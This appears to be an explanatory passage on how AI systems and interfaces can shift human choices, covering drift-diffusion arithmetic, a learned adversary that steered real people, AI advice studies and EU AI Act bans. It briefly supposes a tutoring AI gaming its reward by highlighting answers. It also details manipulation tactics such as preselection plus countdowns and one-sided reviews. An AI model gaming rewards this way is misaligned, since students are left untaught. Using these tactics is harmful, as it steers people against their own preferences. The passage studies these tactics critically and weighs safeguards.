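A direct test of the timing rule would randomize who gets a notification and when. The developer could use half of the results to estimate how the effect rises and fades and calculate the best time, then check in the other half whether people notified near that time were more likely to open the app. Xu and Zhang's trial is much smaller than the watch-time dataset, but in it a controller determined what real people saw.

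## Using predictions to change what a person chooses

A progress bar or a notification influences when a person acts. A recommendation, a preselected option or a countdown can also change what they choose. In the drift-diffusion model, these influences can shift the starting point, change the drift or lower the boundary. Each of these changes affects the person's answers and response times differently.

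### Three ways to move a choice

Suppose a customer has no preference between a blue jacket and a green one, and the website has already selected the blue one. Her drift is zero. If the preselection moves her starting point from 0 to 0.2 towards blue, with the boundary and noise at 1, she will choose blue 60% of the time. Noise is as likely to push her evidence up as down, so the evidence ends, on average, where it started. It ends at +a with probability P and at −a otherwise. If x₀ is the starting point, then a(2P − 1) = x₀, and

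$$P=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{x_0}{a}\right)$$

Information and attention change the drift instead. A review praising the blue jacket's lining gives her more evidence for blue, and a larger photograph may do the same by keeping her eyes on that jacket. A drift of 0.2 towards blue makes her choose it 60% of the time, just as the head start does. Her average decision takes almost as long in both cases, 0.96 seconds with the head start and 0.99 seconds with the drift, so we can't tell from the share and the average time which of the two the website changed.

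The timing of individual choices is more informative. With the head start, blue accounts for 77% of the choices made at a quarter of a second but only 52% of those made at one second, whereas with the drift it accounts for 60% at both times. The two also respond differently to caution. If she doubles her boundary, blue gets only 55% of her choices with the head start but 69% with the drift. A designer could therefore ask some customers to take their time and see whether the effect of a suggestion shrinks, as it would with a head start, or grows, as it would with a change in drift.

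Real data can be harder to interpret. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested people on images with small alterations designed to fool image classifiers. The alterations significantly biased quick answers but not slow ones. This pattern resembles the effect of a head start, even though the researchers had changed the evidence. The same pattern could arise if the alterations worked better on some images than on others, as it does when questions vary in difficulty.

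Hurry lowers the boundary. If a person with a drift of 0.5 halves her boundary from 1 to 0.5, her accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.62 and her mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.24 seconds. On its own, hurry favours neither option and just makes her choices more random. But it strengthens a head start, because 0.2 is a larger part of the way to a nearer boundary. For any drift other than zero, the probability of choosing blue is

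$$P=\frac{1-e^{-2v(a+x_0)/s^2}}{1-e^{-4va/s^2}}$$

Now suppose the customer mildly prefers green, so her drift towards blue is −0.5. The table shows how often she chooses blue anyway.

| | Boundary at 1 | Boundary at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No preselection | 27% | 38% |
| Blue preselected (start at 0.2) | 36% | 59% |

She chooses blue more than half the time when the preselection is combined with a countdown that halves her boundary, but not with either alone, even though she prefers green throughout.

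These calculations assume that each influence changes only one part of the model. But a customer may also take a preselected option as the shop's recommendation, which would give her a reason to choose it and so change her drift.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a recurrent network on records of people doing a task to predict each person's next action from what had happened so far. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to push the network towards a target behaviour, and then tested the adversary on people recruited online. Their method steered people's choices without using response times or a model of evidence. Xu and Zhang later followed the same order, starting with simulated students and then moving to real ones.

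In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply assign more to the target square. The researchers trained the network on 484 people and tested the adversary on another 157, who chose the target square 70% of the time.

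In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the simulated person settled on it. It then assigned rewards to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, which used up those rewards without the person seeing them. Some simulated people tended to return to the target square after an unrewarded try at the other one, so the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square immediately after such a try.

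Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% with the 50% that equal numbers of rewards might suggest, not with a group that received rewards at random times. Still, a 20-point gap is large, and their other simulations suggest that the adversary's success depended on an accurate model of people. The adversary trained on the network that imitated people achieved 76% against that network, while one trained on a standard learning algorithm achieved only 58%. The first adversary kept most of its advantage with real people.

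The next task tested self-control. Over 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared but couldn't change how many there were. People made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the rare symbols came at random. The adversary received no information about how any individual was responding, so the increase came from predictions about people in general. The adversary put more of the rare symbols near the end, when people in the training data had made more errors.

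The last task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and chose how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee decided how much to send back. The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible as the trustee and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. Against real people, the first earned more than a trustee that repaid at random, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. The profit-seeking trustee repaid generously at first to win people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

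In the task with the squares, people always received the reward that the adversary had assigned to their choice. The adversary misled them only by controlling which true facts they were likely to see. A shop could mislead customers in the same way by making some genuine reviews easier to see than others.

### Advice from real and imaginary AI systems

An AI adviser usually influences people more openly, by recommending an answer. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024) modelled how three forms of AI assistance change people's decisions. Participants judged whether a patient had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence immediately. A second group gave their own answer before seeing the recommendation. A third saw which two facts had influenced the AI most, but not its recommendation, and a fourth had no help. The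 AI was right 87% of the time. The analysis covered 202 people, who each judged 30 patients.

The model first estimates how much weight people without help give to each fact. It then treats the assistance as a change in those weights. For an immediate recommendation, a simplified version is

$$P(\text{yes})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+k\,c\,\delta)\cdot x}}$$

Here x contains the facts about the patient, and w contains the person's usual weights. The AI's confidence is c, and k is +1 if the AI recommends "yes" and −1 if it recommends "no". The change δ measures how far this person follows the AI, and it is negative for someone who tends to do the opposite.

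Suppose w·x is −0.4, so a person has a 40% probability of saying "yes". The AI recommends "yes" with a confidence of 0.9, and δ·x is 1. This adds 0.9 to w·x, giving a total of 0.5 and raising the probability to 62%, so the model predicts "yes" instead of "no".

Li and colleagues fitted a logistic formula to choices alone, so they can't separate a change in drift from a change in boundary. A head start could also change the choices in a similar way. Adding response times to the same experiment could help show whether a recommendation gave people more evidence or just made them stop sooner.

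To test the predictions, Li and colleagues fitted the model to half of each person's answers and predicted the other half.

| Assistance | Li and colleagues' model | Best standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate recommendation | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Recommendation after the person's own answer | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| Important facts only | 71.5% | 72.8% |

Li and colleagues' model had an advantage of a few points for immediate recommendations, which may come partly from extra data. The model started with what it had learned from the group that had no help, while the standard models had to learn about each person from about 15 answers. For cases where people answer first, the comparison also omits the simpler method of predicting that they will keep their first answer.

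The size of the influence depended on how people scored on a three-question test that separates those who reflect from those who go with a tempting first answer. Immediate recommendations had more influence on reflective people. Highlighted facts had more influence on intuitive people than on those with middle scores, but not significantly more than on reflective people. Li and colleagues suggest that reflective people may have noticed how accurate the AI was. But people got no feedback on its accuracy during these tasks, so they could judge it only against their own opinions.

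People's beliefs about an AI system can also affect them even when the system does nothing. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told people that an AI would adjust the pace of a task to their stress levels and performance. There was no AI, and the pace varied at random. On each trial a letter flashed for 50 milliseconds, and people said which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. Everyone did the task both with the pretend AI "active" and with it "inactive".

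In the data from 58 people, the average response time was 604 milliseconds and accuracy was 90.07% with the AI supposedly active, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35% without it. The fitted drift-diffusion model had a higher drift and a slightly higher boundary when people thought the AI was active, so they seemed to gather evidence faster and to be a little more careful. A lower boundary could also have made people faster, but it would have made them less accurate.

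The effect is small, less than a third of the 23 milliseconds that practice saved between the first and second halves of the experiment. It is also unclear whether belief caused it. Only 27 of the 64 people questioned said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI, and the effect didn't vary with how much people said they had believed. The word "active" on the screen might have made people try harder whether or not they believed it. Either way, researchers who compare a real AI aid with no aid may credit the aid with an improvement that a fake one would also have produced.

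Kloft and colleagues told half the participants that the AI made people's performance worse. Most still expected to do better with it, and the description had no clear effect on speed or accuracy. A warning that an AI system is unreliable may therefore do little to lower people's expectations.

### Reading a decision as it forms

*From DDMs to DNNs* (Gopnarayan, Aru and Gluth, 2023) proposes that AI systems should learn from the course of a decision as well as its result. Researchers mostly train networks to predict choices. Gopnarayan and colleagues would also train them to predict response times, eye movements, pupil size, mouse movements or brain recordings. The networks could also learn from data simulated with a drift-diffusion model. Gopnarayan and colleagues suggest testing the networks on new kinds of decisions, to check whether they have learned something about people or only a shortcut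 that works on familiar tasks.

In one of their examples, a person asks a household robot for some fruit. The robot suggests an orange, infers from the person's hesitation that the orange wasn't good enough, and offers an apple. In another, a shopping website tracks a customer's mouse movements. If she keeps returning to a category without buying, the site infers that she is interested but unsure, and might offer her a discount or show her similar products.

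The examples interpret hesitation differently. Hesitation over the orange indicates a poor suggestion, while hesitation on the website goes with strong interest. Gopnarayan and colleagues suggest that a long pause when a family chooses its dinner may indicate a desire for variety. Each interpretation calls for a different response, and the pause could also come from caution or distraction. The robot could settle this by asking, "Would you like something else?"

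Even an imperfect reading of hesitation would help someone who wants to change a customer's choice. A push that adds 0.2 to the drift towards blue raises an indifferent customer's chance of choosing blue from 50% to 60%. If the customer has a drift of 2 towards green, the same push raises that chance only from 1.8% to 2.7%. Slow choices often come from weak preferences, so a shop can use them to find the customers it could most easily sway.

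Gopnarayan and colleagues say that experiments are still needed to show how well their approach works. None of these four works combines all the parts. Dezfouli and colleagues and Li and colleagues both predicted choices without using response times. Kloft and colleagues used the drift-diffusion model to analyse an aid that did nothing. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) addresses the related problem of when an AI should give advice.

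A full test would first estimate each person's drift, boundary and non-decision time from their earlier answers. A predictor would then identify moments when the person probably had too little evidence, and the system would offer advice at those moments. A comparison group would get the same advice equally often, but at times unrelated to their own hesitation, as in the matched trial suggested for the progress bar.

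### A tutor and a shop

A student might pause over 61 ≡ 25 (mod 4) because she is unsure how to subtract 25 from 61. A tutoring program could remind her how borrowing works, which would help her reason through the question and should raise her drift on similar questions later. The program could instead highlight "true", which would shift her starting point toward the right answer and improve today's score without teaching her anything. It could also show a countdown, which would make her answer sooner with less evidence.

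A program rewarded for correct answers per minute might learn to highlight answers instead of showing the reminder, since highlighting is the quickest way to raise that rate. A better reward would depend on how the student does a week later without the program. That takes longer to measure but is closer to what she and her teacher want.

Hurrying someone can still be in their interest. Halving the boundary in the earlier example lowers accuracy by 11 percentage points and saves 0.68 seconds. This is worthwhile if the person values a second at more than about 16% of the value of a right answer. Someone sorting holiday photographs might accept that, but someone checking a prescription should not. The system needs to use the person's own values for time and accuracy, because the designer's may be very different.

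A tutor that reacts to slowness can also misjudge students. Suppose it offers help whenever an answer takes more than 6 seconds. One student averages 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If her times follow a bell curve, she gets help on about 9% of questions. Another student reasons just as fast but needs 2 more seconds to read, perhaps because the questions are not in her first language, so she gets help on half of them. Comparing each student with her own usual time would remove this difference. That comparison wouldn't help a student who is slow because she checks her work, and a countdown would discourage the checking that makes her accurate.

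Students should know that the program uses their response times, and they should be able to turn this off. But knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. Xu and Zhang's students still tried to beat the progress bar even though they knew there was no penalty when it filled up. Students may also find it hard to refuse a program that the rest of the class is using, so a notice on the screen is weak evidence that a student has agreed.

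A shop has less reason than a tutor to want what the user wants, because it earns money when a customer buys, even if she later regrets it. It also has a commercial reason to record response times. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports that, in several consumer experiments, the drift-diffusion model predicted choices better than a standard model based on choices alone.

When a customer hesitates between two jackets, the shop could show her the measurements of both or tell her she can return either. This helps her choose the one she prefers. Preselecting one jacket or showing a false countdown could get her to buy the one she likes less, as in the earlier table. A discount is harder to judge because it benefits the customer who gets it, but if the shop offers it only to people who hesitate, those who decide quickly pay more.

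Influence can be unfair even when it only adds information. The shop might show a hesitant customer only the five-star reviews, all of them genuine, much as the adversary in the task with the squares hid some rewards. More time wouldn't protect her, because she would keep accumulating one-sided evidence. The shop could check for this by withholding the intervention from a random group of customers and comparing how many in each group returned the jacket or regretted buying it. If the intervention raised both sales and regret, it probably didn't help people find what they wanted.

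### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

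*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explains that all these conditions must hold at once. One of its examples of a subliminal technique is misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss the rest. This resembles a change to the drift. Another is "temporal manipulation", which alters people's sense of time and makes them impatient. This resembles a change to the boundary. Neither technique is illegal unless the other conditions also hold.

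Under the guidelines, the ban can cover a system that learns manipulative techniques during training, even if nobody intended it to. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned its tactics this way. Providers of banned systems and organisations that use them face fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

The ban probably doesn't cover the jacket, even if the shop uses a false countdown, because of the condition about significant harm. It could cover a loan. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint says the prohibited practices include AI-enabled designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments". Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This could matter if a shop pressured people whose slow responses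 came from a disability. The guidelines note that consumer and data protection law still apply, so a practice that Article 5 allows may be illegal under those laws.

According to the guidelines, the Act doesn't apply to systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as studies of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli. A separate exemption covers product development but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company can't rely on it to try out a manipulative design on its live customers.

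### Emotions, typing and the current rules

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which includes data about behavioural characteristics. The guidelines count keystrokes as biometric data, but not written text, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025). The ban therefore stops a school's tutoring program from inferring frustration from the rhythm of a student's typing, but not from the words she types.

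It is less clear whether the Act bans inferring confidence from the time of a single click. Its examples of emotions include satisfaction, embarrassment and excitement, but not confidence or doubt. However, Future of Privacy Forum notes that the guidelines treat attitudes as emotions, so that developers cannot avoid the ban by renaming what they infer. It is also uncertain whether one response time counts as biometric data, as a typing pattern does. A program that uses response times only to estimate how hard a question is would be less likely to fall under the ban, because it infers nothing about how the student feels.

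Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions, such as a student's plan to drop out. Freshfields reads the guidelines as extending the ban to these systems, while the Future of Privacy Forum points out that Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions.

This ban does not cover a shop that infers its customers' emotions from their typing, because the shop is not their employer or school. The Act classes such a system as high-risk, which brings extra duties. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the postponement also covers high-risk systems used in education. The transparency rules in Article 50, which include a duty to tell people when an emotion recognition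 system is in use, have applied since 2 August 2026.

The amendment left the existing bans in place and added two more, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes the new bans as concerning material such as non-consensual intimate images, not influence on choices. The Commission's guidelines remain non-binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what Article 5 means. Future of Privacy Forum's undated *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no enforcement action under the Act had emerged when it was written. Without decisions in real cases, a developer has little guidance on how much harm is "significant" or when a countdown impairs an informed decision.
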